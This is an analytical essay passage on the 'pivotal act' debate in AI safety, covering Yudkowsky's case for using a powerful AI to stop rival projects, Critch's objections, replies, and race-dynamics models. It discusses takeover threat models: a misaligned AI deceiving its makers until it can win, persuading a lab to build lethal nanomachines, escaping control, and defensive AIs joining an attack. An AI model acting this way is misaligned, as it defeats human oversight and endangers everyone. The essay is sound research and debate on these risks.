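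The Baruch Plan does rather well on reversibility. Acheson's committee had wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed, and Baruch kept that idea. By contrast, nobody could have reversed an atomic attack on Soviet cities, and a world government imposed afterwards would have been only as correctable as the victors chose to make it.

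### What the absence of nuclear war can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Cold War ended peacefully in 1991. This is evidence against the view that war was practically certain, though it does not refute Russell and von Neumann outright. Von Neumann's remark suggests he held that view, since there is little reason to bomb today instead of tomorrow unless war is coming anyway.

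The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against near-certain predictions of it, but much weaker evidence against more moderate ones. Suppose that in 1950 someone was evenly split between two theories, one giving a 95% chance of nuclear war over the following decades and the other a 10% chance. Peace is eighteen times as likely on the second theory, so after decades without a war they should give the first only about a 5% chance of being true. If the first theory had instead put the chance of war at 50%, they should still give it about 36%, so decades of peace would be only weak evidence that the world had been safe rather than lucky.

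Experts still disagree about how lucky the world was to avoid nuclear war. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on a record of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, think war was very unlikely throughout.

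If Lundgren is right, Russell was not foolish to fear a world with two nuclear powers, and those who rejected his ultimatum took a serious risk and were lucky. That would not show that the ultimatum was the better choice, because nobody knows how Stalin would have answered it or what kind of world government would have followed.

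## Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky's pivotal act is a plan for using a machine that nobody has built yet, whereas the people who wanted to exploit the American atomic monopoly were arguing about a weapon that already existed. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He expects AGI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. He thinks whoever first builds an AGI they can control will have a short time to stop everyone else from building one they can't control.

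### A guarded term

*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment theory, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." The billion-year horizon excludes ordinary good works. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would not be pivotal because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards.

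Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that settled humanity's future, including an AI destroying the world. This caused confusion, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so a question such as "how hard are pivotal acts?" had two very different answers. On 16 November a colleague rewrote the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to restrict the term to good events. The new usage is clearer, but it makes success part of the definition. A project that destroys the world's AI chips and starts a war that ruins civilisation has not performed a pivotal act, and the people deciding whether to go ahead can't know beforehand whether their act will count as one.

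Arbital calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should take special care not to stretch it, because otherwise they could claim that almost any project is saving the world. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who would rather write about unemployed truck drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step is possible, but truck drivers are one small influence among thousands.

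The entry explains the distinction with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, and the few aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a catastrophe. The dealing continues until an ace appears, so ordinary cards such as a chess program or a voice assistant make no difference, however early they turn up. A joker that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace would matter enormously, for good or ill. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be valuable, but Arbital does not count it as pivotal.

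But thirty cards of that last kind would be very valuable, and someone who searches only for pivotal cards will miss them all. Critics of the concept make a similar point about nuclear power stations, which are safe mainly because engineers have added many layers of protection, and only occasionally because somebody does something heroic. Defenders reply that AGI is unlike anything before it, and that many modest improvements may never be enough to end the danger. The guard keeps people honest about how little most projects achieve, but it also tilts the search towards drastic measures before anyone has compared them with moderate ones.

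Not all of Arbital's examples involve stopping rivals. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are far smarter than anyone alive today. Another is to have an AI scan the brains of perhaps fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking per day, so they could work on alignment without hurrying. This would greatly improve the odds of saving the world, though they might still fail. A third is a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, much like the one Bostrom describes, is only a borderline case of a pivotal act.

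### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in a long written debate with Richard Ngo, a researcher working on AI governance, in the autumn of 2021, and again in June 2022 in a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several groups will be able to build AGI soon after the first one does.
2. One misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.
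3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop all of these groups.
4. No AI weak enough to be safe can stop them either.
5. A powerful AI must therefore do it, and its makers should limit it to that one task so that it is as safe as possible.

Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating microscopic machines and releases them into the open air to melt every GPU in the world. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train most large AI systems.

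Yudkowsky does not propose to do this. Aligning the machines to find chips in every kind of building and leave everything else alone would be needlessly hard. He chose the example because it slightly overestimates how much power a real pivotal act would need, and because he could tell anyone outraged by it that he wasn't planning it. He said he had an easier act in mind that was just as far outside what politicians would consider.

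This did not reassure some readers, since Yudkowsky was still recommending something comparably extreme. Others found the indirection useful because it made clear that the discussion was theoretical. But nobody can criticise a plan that its author has not described, so by Mill's reasoning Yudkowsky's view of its safety deserves less trust, even if he had good reasons for withholding the details.

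### The danger from rivals (premises 1 to 3)

Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few groups had AGI. In 2022 he wrote that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five other groups could too. He argued that the chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms.

The argument doesn't depend on these exact figures, but the leading project must be fairly sure that its lead is short. With a lead of ten years, it could publish its evidence and let governments decide. The best evidence against a short lead is the concentration of the chip industry. Carl Shulman, who joined the debate, pointed out that advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which relies on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He had thought that locking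 down AI chips would take an international effort on the level of the Second World War, but now said it might take one on the level of the First. A lockdown would weaken over time, because better algorithms need fewer chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years.

To support the second premise, Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins. This produces microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody has built such machines, and the case that they are possible is theoretical. But he treats them as the minimum a superintelligence could do, and assumes it would find something better.

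The argument can hold even if any one rival is unlikely to build a fatal AI, because there are several rivals. If each of five groups had an independent 20% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67%. But the risks would probably not be independent, because the groups would use similar methods. If one group's AI turned out safe, the others' might too, and if the risks were perfectly correlated, the combined risk would be only 20%.

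Early misaligned systems that did visible but limited harm would count against the premise, since people could learn from them. Ngo expected such examples to accumulate and greatly strengthen the case for caution. Yudkowsky answers that some of the worst failures will first appear in systems already able to kill everyone. An AI that deceives its makers until it is strong enough to win would give little warning.

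On the third premise, that persuasion and regulation won't work, he and Ngo could argue from history. Ngo guessed that the United States and China could keep every other country from leading in AI with about as much competent effort as the bans on chemical and biological weapons had taken. Yudkowsky thought this was wholly false, because chemical weapons were horrible and nobody was making a fortune from them, while an AI ban would mean closing profitable factories in allied countries, probably under threat of force. Shulman added that the biological weapons ban had failed, because the Soviet Union agreed to it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ngo ended up less optimistic about governance than when he started, but he still thought governments would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID.

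Yudkowsky also said he would be more optimistic about a few great powers controlling AGI, as they have more or less controlled nuclear weapons, if more powerful AGI brought no extra wealth, progress depended entirely on hardware, and it was clear when a system became able to destroy the world. None of these conditions seems likely to hold, which supports his pessimism. But this shows only that AI is harder to control than uranium, not that controlling it is hopeless.

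Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts much of this. In his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if there were a consensus about the risk. But he doubts that a pivotal act is the only way to prevent AI from disempowering humanity.

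### Why a weak AI would not do (premises 4 and 5)

Yudkowsky argues that "There are no pivotal weak acts," meaning acts by which an AI could end the danger without being dangerous itself. People had looked for one without finding it, he wrote, and there was no reason why one should exist. If ordinary human abilities were enough to stop every rival, somebody could do it now without waiting for AI. An AI that can stop every rival despite the combined opposition of the world's other powers has to be much more capable than people in some respect, so it can't be safe merely because it is weak. Arbital makes the same point with a rock that has "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but doesn't save anyone.

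Mathematics was the most promising exception. Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI that only produced machine-checkable proofs might be much easier to make safe. He said that if proving some theorem would save the world, finding that theorem would immediately become the best line of research. Nobody has named such a theorem. AI has since become very good at proving theorems, but this has not ended the race between AI projects.

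Ngo offered other candidates. An AI might speed up alignment research, make it possible to monitor every AGI project, or produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders act. Yudkowsky thought that alignment research would require an AI to write AI code and understand human psychology in detail, and that both were more dangerous than designing microscopic machines. He called superhuman persuasion "just about the worst domain to try to align". He thought monitoring was either politically impossible or, in a form governments would accept, too leaky, and he asked why people shouldn't do it now if it could work.

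That question is weaker than it looks. An AI with no superhuman abilities could still make monitoring much cheaper, for instance by reading millions of inspection records, and governments may then accept monitoring they would have refused as too expensive. The evidence for premise 4 is mainly that some clever people failed to think of a counterexample. This has some value, but the premise is that no such act exists, so a single good idea would refute it. Since the next step is to build something that could kill everyone, proponents of the premise ought to be very confident that it is true.

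The AI in premise 5 is what Arbital calls a limited or "Task" AGI. Its operators give it particular jobs, and it does not pursue goals of its own choosing for the whole future. The central question for its designers is which job would end the danger without requiring the AI's most dangerous abilities. For example, an AI that designs tiny machines might not need to understand people well enough to manipulate them.

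Yudkowsky doubts that this would work by default. He says you can't easily build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. In the same way, an AI able to invent new technology in the open world could probably do much else, including deceive its operators. Ngo was more hopeful, because he thought training could produce systems that understand a great deal but have little tendency to pursue goals of their own, and that people could do whatever the AIs could not.

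The makers would also have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. They could test weaker versions, but they could not practise burning all the world's GPUs a thousand times without people noticing. Premise 5 therefore implicitly claims that somebody will have solved enough of alignment in time, which Yudkowsky does not think anyone is on course to do. He describes what researchers would need to achieve, and his argument does not justify trying with the methods available now.

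### Strengthening defences instead

A project with a safe and powerful AI could use it to make the world harder to attack. The AI might find and repair weaknesses in software, detect new diseases early, and watch for AIs that had escaped their makers' control. The argument that somebody must prevent anyone from building a misaligned AI, because one could kill everyone, passes quickly over this option.

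In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) works through a scenario of this type with an imaginary AI company called Magma and an imaginary international agency. Once aligned and very capable systems become available, the two deploy them with governments and through commercial and nonprofit channels, to help with defence, deterrence and hardening. They share more information with cautious developers than with careless ones. Governments take part from the start, and no single event has to end the danger.

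*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that the case for a pre-emptive strike rests on the assumption that attack is easier than defence. If machines that reliably defeated Yudkowsky's microscopic killers were as easy to build as the killers, his example would no longer support a pivotal act, and building defences would make at least as much sense as striking first.

A defence against one weapon is not enough, however, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose another. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, since the defence must protect many weak points and the attacker needs only one success. With ten possible routes of attack and an independent 95% chance of holding each, the defenders would hold all ten only about 60% of the time. If defensive AI did shift the balance decisively, though, the world would have less need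 for difficult agreements such as a pause.

In 2022, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked whether careful people who already had AGIs under control could protect the world from somebody else's out-of-control AGI. He was pessimistic, because destruction is often easier than protection and an out-of-control AI need not care whom it hurts. It could release a plague, while the defenders would have to keep everybody alive. The defenders would also have to obey the law, persuade people who doubted the danger, and keep humans checking what their own AIs did, which would slow them down. The most effective defenses might be so intrusive that no government would allow them until it was too late.

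Byrnes's analysis suggests that a purely defensive strategy is risky, but it doesn't show that a pivotal act is better. Both plans need an aligned AI, and the defensive one can be useful even if it only partly works. But the defensive plan could fail if AI systems in general are misaligned, because the ones guarding humanity may be misaligned too and could join the attack. Misalignment would also ruin a pivotal act, probably faster, because a single AI would have the power to overcome everyone at once.

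### Two sets of numbers

The threshold formula from the discussion of Mill can show how far apart a believer and a sceptic are.

Yudkowsky supplies a rough upper limit for the believer's *c*, the chance that the attempt itself causes a catastrophe; the other values are invented. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI able to perform a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Treating that outcome as equal to extinction is somewhat unfair to him, because it need not kill everyone.

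| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that rivals cause a catastrophe (*p*) | 95% | 15% |
| Chance that the attempt causes one (*c*) | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that the attempt works (*s*) | 50% | 30% |
| Threshold that *p* must exceed | 67% | 45% |
| Total risk if the project acts | 74% | 28% |

The believer should act, since by their estimate acting would cut the risk from 95% to 74%, but the sceptic should not, since by their own estimate it would nearly double the risk. Someone who is almost sure of doom can thus rationally accept a plan that would still probably end in disaster, which explains much of why the two sides struggle to understand each other.

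The believer's estimates may be inconsistent, though. If alignment is so difficult that rivals will almost certainly fail at it, the project planning the pivotal act will probably find it difficult too, so the belief that raises *p* should also raise *c* and lower *s*. With a *c* of 80% and an *s* of 20%, the threshold is 95%, and the believer's case no longer holds. To keep it, the project must believe that it is much better at alignment than its rivals, and its own staff are badly placed to judge whether that is true.

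The table also leaves out other options. Suppose a treaty has only a 30% chance of stopping the rivals and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the believer's *p* of 95%, the total risk is about 67%, which is lower than the 74% for the pivotal act, even though the treaty fails more than two times in three. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that treaties have very poor prospects, and it isn't enough that they will probably fail. (MIRI itself later put its effort into a treaty.)

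### What happens after the act

Even if the plan succeeded in melting the world's GPUs, the chip factories would remain. Every government would regard the project as an enemy, and some have nuclear weapons. If the project could not defend itself, governments would destroy it, replace the chips and resume AI development, with much more fear and less willingness to cooperate than before.

In the 2021 debate, Shulman estimated that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, it would take between two and ten years to replace them. Yudkowsky thought this sounded reasonable. So even an act that destroyed the factories as well would probably gain less than a decade, unless somebody then prevented the rebuilding.

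To prevent it, the project would have to be able to defeat or deter every army in the world. It might also have to govern, or persuade existing governments to do what it wanted. It would then be close to Bostrom's singleton. An AI that can do all this safely needs to understand war, politics and people, and it is hard to see which abilities its makers could leave out. But a limited AI was supposed to let its makers avoid solving alignment in general. If keeping the peace afterwards takes an AI with nearly every ability, premise 5 loses most of its appeal.

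Defenders have several answers, one of which is that the act need not provoke anyone. Very effective propaganda might persuade governments, or the machines that melt GPUs might stay in the environment, almost impossible to remove, and do nothing except melt GPUs. But the propaganda would require superhuman persuasion, the ability that Yudkowsky least wanted to give an AI. The machines would need a definition of a GPU, and engineers with a strong motive would look for chips that fell outside it.

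A better answer is that the act only has to buy time. In a comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, a reader notes that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining control over the world forever or keeping any other AGI from gaining it for the foreseeable future, and that the second might be much easier. If researchers, perhaps as fast-running copies of themselves, used that time to solve alignment, the project would not need to rule for long.

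In a discussion titled *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant argued that a ten-year delay would certainly be pivotal for anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, since it would give them five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. But a world that had lost its chip factories ten years earlier would be different without being obviously better, since delay helps only if somebody has a plan for using it.

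The example raises a problem for the original argument, because a nuclear-armed state could bomb the factories today without any AI. If a ten-year delay counts as pivotal, then premise 4 wrongly suggests that people need an AI to do anything so drastic. If it doesn't count, then neither does melting the GPUs, and the project needs the lasting control that a limited AI was supposed to make unnecessary. A defender can reply that the AI would achieve the delay with far fewer deaths, or would do something with the time that people could not. Both replies are reasonable, but they require a more capable AI.

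Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes an aftermath in which governments have less reason to retaliate. He hopes that whoever holds the first AGI will declare a global moratorium on developing and spreading other AGIs, and promise to share the benefits widely so that other governments agree, at least on paper. They would use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Then they would have it work out how to align an AI with human values in general, and launch a superintelligence that acts on those values, before someone ruthless could seize control and create a permanent dictatorship. According to Herd, Byrnes reached similar conclusions by a somewhat different route.

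This plan accounts for the risk of retaliation, and sharing the benefits might well win over some governments. But most governments would be agreeing while watched by an AGI they could not resist. Mistakes would also become harder to correct as the plan went on. People can rebuild melted chips, and they might persuade the keepers of a moratorium to relax it. Once the keepers had launched a superintelligence to act on human values, an error in their account of those values could be permanent, because the moratorium would have ensured that no rival AI existed to oppose the superintelligence.

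## Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act, and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction and that humanity needs to change course, but he objects to one company planning to force that change. Most arguments about pivotal acts concern the day a project uses its AI and the years that follow. Critch thinks the trouble starts much earlier, when a group decides to carry out a pivotal act.

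Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022) sets out this objection in reply to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Some were joking, or half joking, when they said a laboratory should melt the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but at least a dozen were serious when he pressed them. He wrote partly to discourage the jokes, which he thought could badly frighten anyone who took them literally.

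### The harms of the intention

Critch uses "force" to mean anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. For example, a project might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their hardware without hurting anyone. It might also demonstrate some frightening power and tell them to shut down "or else". Critch even counts AI-generated mass media campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means.

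For years before any AGI existed, an institution planning a pivotal act would need staff who could accept a very adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects these staff to distrust neighbouring institutions and collaborate badly, until other people no longer want to work with them.

Critch also expects distrust inside the institution. As it grows, its members stop knowing one another well, and some leave for the organisations they were supposed to work against. New recruits who question the official view start to look like outsiders, and their colleagues wonder who might defect. If the team ever gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Critch thinks it would then be hard to stop the team from doing something rash that makes extinction more likely.

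Critch offers no cases to support these predictions. The Manhattan Project is an obvious counterexample, since it kept many thousands of people working on a secret weapon. But a government at war ran it, and one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, still passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The prediction about internal distrust seems the most worrying. By the time it has to decide whether to use its AI, a team that treats disagreement as disloyalty will tend to have lost the people who would have told it that the AI was unsafe.

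### The step that Critch rejects

Critch sets out the argument he kept hearing like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. So the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to destroy the other groups' hardware.

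Critch accepts the first two steps, except that in the second he would say "the world", rather than "the group", allows other projects to continue. Most of his case depends on that change. If other projects are dangerous, somebody should stop them, but it doesn't follow that the company with the first AGI should.

Critch also describes an alternative, in which a company shows influential, neutral outsiders the surprising abilities it will probably develop on the way to AGI. These outsiders, who had not believed such things were possible, can then help bring in regulation. Critch does not want to leave regulation entirely to governments, and expects the industry to contribute advice and infrastructure.

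Critch is right that the conclusion does not follow from the first two steps. It also requires the premise that nobody else will act in time, which Yudkowsky states and defends. One commenter thought it unfair to call the argument a fallacy, since the people Critch was criticising were more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions. The commenter saw no use in saying that a job belonged to the United Nations if nobody could make the United Nations care, and did not consider "Humanity should do X" a plan. Critch's charge holds against people who never noticed the missing premise, but not against those who have argued for it.

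One weakness of Critch's alternative is that a company that shows regulators something alarming also shows investors and rival states that such AI can be built. Another commenter expected impressive AI to create far more economic pressure to build it than political pressure to restrain it.

Critch liked a third commenter's description of the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no special technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. On this view, a pivotal act is at the technical end of the range, and a project could move some way toward the political end by winning over a few governments.

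### An emergency shutdown and who prepares it

Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is developing AGI unsafely. He suggests electromagnetic pulses from non-nuclear devices, which disable electronics and do much less other damage than bombs. But he rejects the idea that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these capabilities.

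Critch objects partly to the act itself. Invading other people's property to destroy their equipment is already dangerous, and using an AGI to do it, or even to plan it, adds the risk that the AGI is deceiving its makers. He also objects to the effects of the plan in the years before the act. Once a company is known to intend it, AI development becomes a contest that only one side can win, and each company tries to keep some control over the future and to apply its own pet theory of safety. Rivals will hear of the plan, if only because staff change jobs, and will fear being physically harmed if an attack on their machines goes wrong. Critch expects frightened people to take more risks.

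The distinction resembles the one between a police force and a citizen who stockpiles weapons in case the neighbours turn out to be criminals. Critch's proposal also takes the decision away from AI companies, which gain commercially whenever a competitor shuts down. But Critch does not say who would hold the emergency power. His example includes using it against a nation, which may well regard the destruction of its data centres as an act of war, whichever institution did it.

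One reader proposed a plan that combined the two ideas. Another thought it reasonable but expected that the company would soon be calculating when to use force, and that the plan could easily turn back into Idea B.

### Pivotal processes

In June 2022 Critch followed this with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Its example of a good outcome is an "AI immune system". In this outcome, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

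If one institution imposed this system on the world, it would be performing a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies separately built different parts, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. He asks readers to assume the system would be enough to make humanity safe, because he is writing about how people might put it in place.

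Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier in some respects, despite the extra coordination. Nobody keeps alarming everyone else by preparing to transform the world alone, and no company has to hire people willing to break into other companies. He points out that the head of such a company would have reason to worry that those employees might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it for their own idea of the greater good. He does not predict that humanity will manage a pivotal process.

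Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could end the danger, and agrees with it. Yudkowsky infers that somebody will have to use a dangerous AI, but Critch concludes that nobody should try to have a single actor end the danger by itself.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the "world global dictatorship" that operated the emitters, how it would monitor every computer on earth, and what violence it would use against countries that refused to submit their machines. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank that these things are frightening. He added that Critch's proposal might sound milder only because it was vaguer, and that nobody could tell whether it was less frightening until Critch described it properly.

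This is a strong reply to the example. A system that catches every rogue AI has to inspect most of the world's large computers, and it could miss one in any country that stays out. A pivotal process could therefore end in something much like Bostrom's singleton, even though no single party set out to build one.

A more practical problem is that the emitters could fire by mistake. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would amount to a missile with a small explosion, and asked how often the system would misfire. What would an emitter in the United States do if it suspected a computer in China or Russia? If the system checked 10,000 data centres once a day and only one check in a million gave a false alarm, it would still attack three or four harmless data centres a year. The same commenter suggested having people review each alarm,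 which would reduce mistakes but also give a fast-moving AI more time.

Another commenter explained why a better detector might not solve this. An imprecise detector either shuts down a great many harmless computers or misses the dangerous ones. The makers of a precise one must either get it right the first time and never change it, or keep updating it as AI improves, and every update gives attackers a chance to get in.

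Critch's argument about piecemeal change partly survives these objections. States that install their own emitters can watch how the first ones perform and stop installing them if the false alarms are intolerable. A surprise attack on the world's chips offers no such chance to observe and stop. But states that are free to stop can also leave gaps in coverage, so the process offers the least protection when it is easiest to correct.

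### Wentworth's comparison

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the most direct reply to the April post. He accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause problems, but thought Critch had listed them without comparing them with anything. He thought the question was whether aiming for a unilateral act would reduce the chance of human extinction much more than aiming for a multilateral one. He said opponents of unilateral acts had to argue either that it would not, or that such acts were so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid them. He assumed most opponents meant the first, but found no argument for it in the post.

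Critch replied that Wentworth was still analysing the act without the intention that had to precede it. He argued that building a project capable of such an act would spread fear and panic among other laboratories. Wentworth said he saw the argument but kept his view. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react, and that this outweighed everything else.

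Wentworth is right that Critch needs to compare a unilateral act with a treaty. But Wentworth did not estimate either option's chance of success, and a large ratio between two small chances does not show which option is better. Suppose a unilateral act has a 10% chance of stopping the rivals and a treaty only 0.1%. Suppose the act also has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the most that Yudkowsky said he would accept, and the treaty a 2% chance. By the formula used earlier, if rivals left alone have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 93% with the act and 95% with the treaty. If the rivals' chance is 50%, the total is about 73% with the act and 51% with the treaty, so the act is much worse even though it is a hundred times as likely to stop them. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that Wentworth's conclusion depends at least as much on his view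 of the danger as on his view of politics.

A reader had compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus engineered to make people favour a ban on dangerous virus research. Wentworth thought a fairer comparison was a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as advertised, he said, one should obviously release it, because official approval would take at least a decade and many people would die of viral diseases in the meantime.

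With those assumptions he has a good case. But by asking readers to set the technical problems aside, he ruled out the possibility that the people releasing the virus were wrong about it. In Mill's terms, he assumed they were infallible before asking whether they should consult anyone. Approval is slow largely because inventors are often wrong about whether their treatments are harmless and whether they work.

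### The failure to ban gain-of-function research

Wentworth's second argument drew on the history of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it. The world had not banned this work despite many ideas for regulating it and many frightening demonstrations, so he doubted that demonstrations of dangerous AI would do better. He added that AI was the harder case because its dangers are less familiar than a plague and it can make people enormously rich.

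The record mostly supports Critch. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how, in early 2012, US officials called in the virologist Michael Imperiale to read two draft papers on attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among people. A foreign government thought one of them too dangerous to post or email. The officials whose agencies had funded the work considered it vital for preparing for a pandemic, while some scientists wondered whether it might start one. This was close to the demonstration Critch has in mind, and no ban followed. The United States paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017.

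However, scientists had largely kept the argument over gain-of-function research to themselves until Covid, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Critch proposes bringing in influential outsiders early, so the virus case is an imperfect test of his plan. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it at home until officials had written a new policy. The order came thirteen years after the meeting in Maryland and five years after a pandemic that some people blamed on a laboratory, and it covered only one country's own funding. If political action on AI takes that long and needs a disaster of that size, Critch's plan will probably be too slow.

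Other readers looked for differences between AI and viruses that might make AI easier to regulate. One suggested that a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would threaten states themselves, which viruses hardly do. Another replied that Covid had strained both the American and Chinese states. Some people proposed campaigning for a gain-of-function ban as practice for an AI ban, partly because failing at it would do less damage than failing to regulate AI, which might turn one political party against AI regulation altogether.

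Yudkowsky used the same comparison, calling Idea A obviously impossible in real life and telling Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. Critch replied that if he were looking on from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that he did not think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. This concedes a lot about the odds, but people inside the world, unlike an outside observer, can influence the result. If everyone who fears AI decides that governments are hopeless, fewer people will try to persuade them and governments will be less likely to act.

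About a year later, Wentworth returned to his comment and said he should probably lose some credit for it, though not necessarily much. There was still no ban on work to make AI more capable, and he did not expect one, but the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping such work.

### A model of the race

Critch's claim that intending a pivotal act makes rivals race is open to question. One commenter thought companies already had enough reasons to race, so a plan to stop rivals would add little. The commercial race since then supports this, because companies did not need a declared pivotal act to start competing.

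A forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, defends something close to Critch's view with a game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. Each attempt to build AGI has a fixed chance of killing everyone. A developer prefers building the first friendly AI to seeing the other build it, and prefers either to extinction. In one version, the first friendly AI stops all other AI development, so the world faces the risk only once, even if both developers race. In the other version, neither developer can stop the other, so the world faces the risk twice if both race.

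As an illustration, give the present situation a value of 0 and extinction a value of −1. Let a friendly AI of one's own be worth 1 and a rival's friendly AI 0.5, and let each attempt have a 60% chance of causing extinction. The average results for one developer are then:

| What the two developers do | If the winner can stop the loser | If neither can stop the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
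| This one races alone | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Only the rival races | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Both race | −0.30 | −0.72 |

If a rival is racing and the winner can stop the loser, joining the race is better than holding back, because the world will take one gamble either way and the developer might as well try to win the race. If neither can stop the other, holding back is much better, because joining adds a second gamble. A credible plan to stop rivals therefore removes a reason for restraint.

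In the example above, mutual restraint easily survives a small chance that the other side races, even though the winner can stop the loser, so the post is wrong to say that this can never happen. A developer who expects the rival to hold back does best by holding back too, and racing is better only if the chance that the rival will race is above two in three. Critch's point about fear is relevant here, since rumours that a competitor plans to destroy one's hardware could raise that estimate above the threshold. Restraint does fail if the risk of extinction from each attempt is lower, at 30%, and the winner can stop the loser, because each developer then does better by racing whatever the other does.

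The result also depends on the assumption that the risk of extinction stays fixed. Real competitors may cut corners, and if racing together raised the risk from 60% to 70%, joining the race would have an expected value of −0.475, worse than the −0.40 from letting the rival go ahead. The model also assumes that the developers are equally strong and choose once, simultaneously, whereas a real laboratory can watch its rivals and change its mind.

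The post also omits a point in favour of pivotal acts. If both developers are going to race anyway, for money or national advantage, a working shutdown means the world takes one gamble instead of two. In the example, this lowers the chance of extinction from 84% to 60%. The same plan can therefore make a race more likely and an unavoidable race less deadly. Which effect is larger depends on how much anyone's decision to race is still open.

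### Whether people should discuss pivotal acts

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts, and people who speak well of them, as unacceptable. Suppose someone thinks such an act will probably be unnecessary but sees a 10% chance that humanity will need one. By making the subject harder to discuss, that person gives up on the scenario in which it is needed. A project that needed to act would then be rushing into a plan that nobody had examined.

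He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". An action can be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators limited the harm from faulty tests by keeping tests off the market, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Bensinger feared that processes with many steps and participants would be safer only in the first sense. They would make a plan's flaws harder to see and delay the most careful projects, which he expected to already be slower than their rivals.

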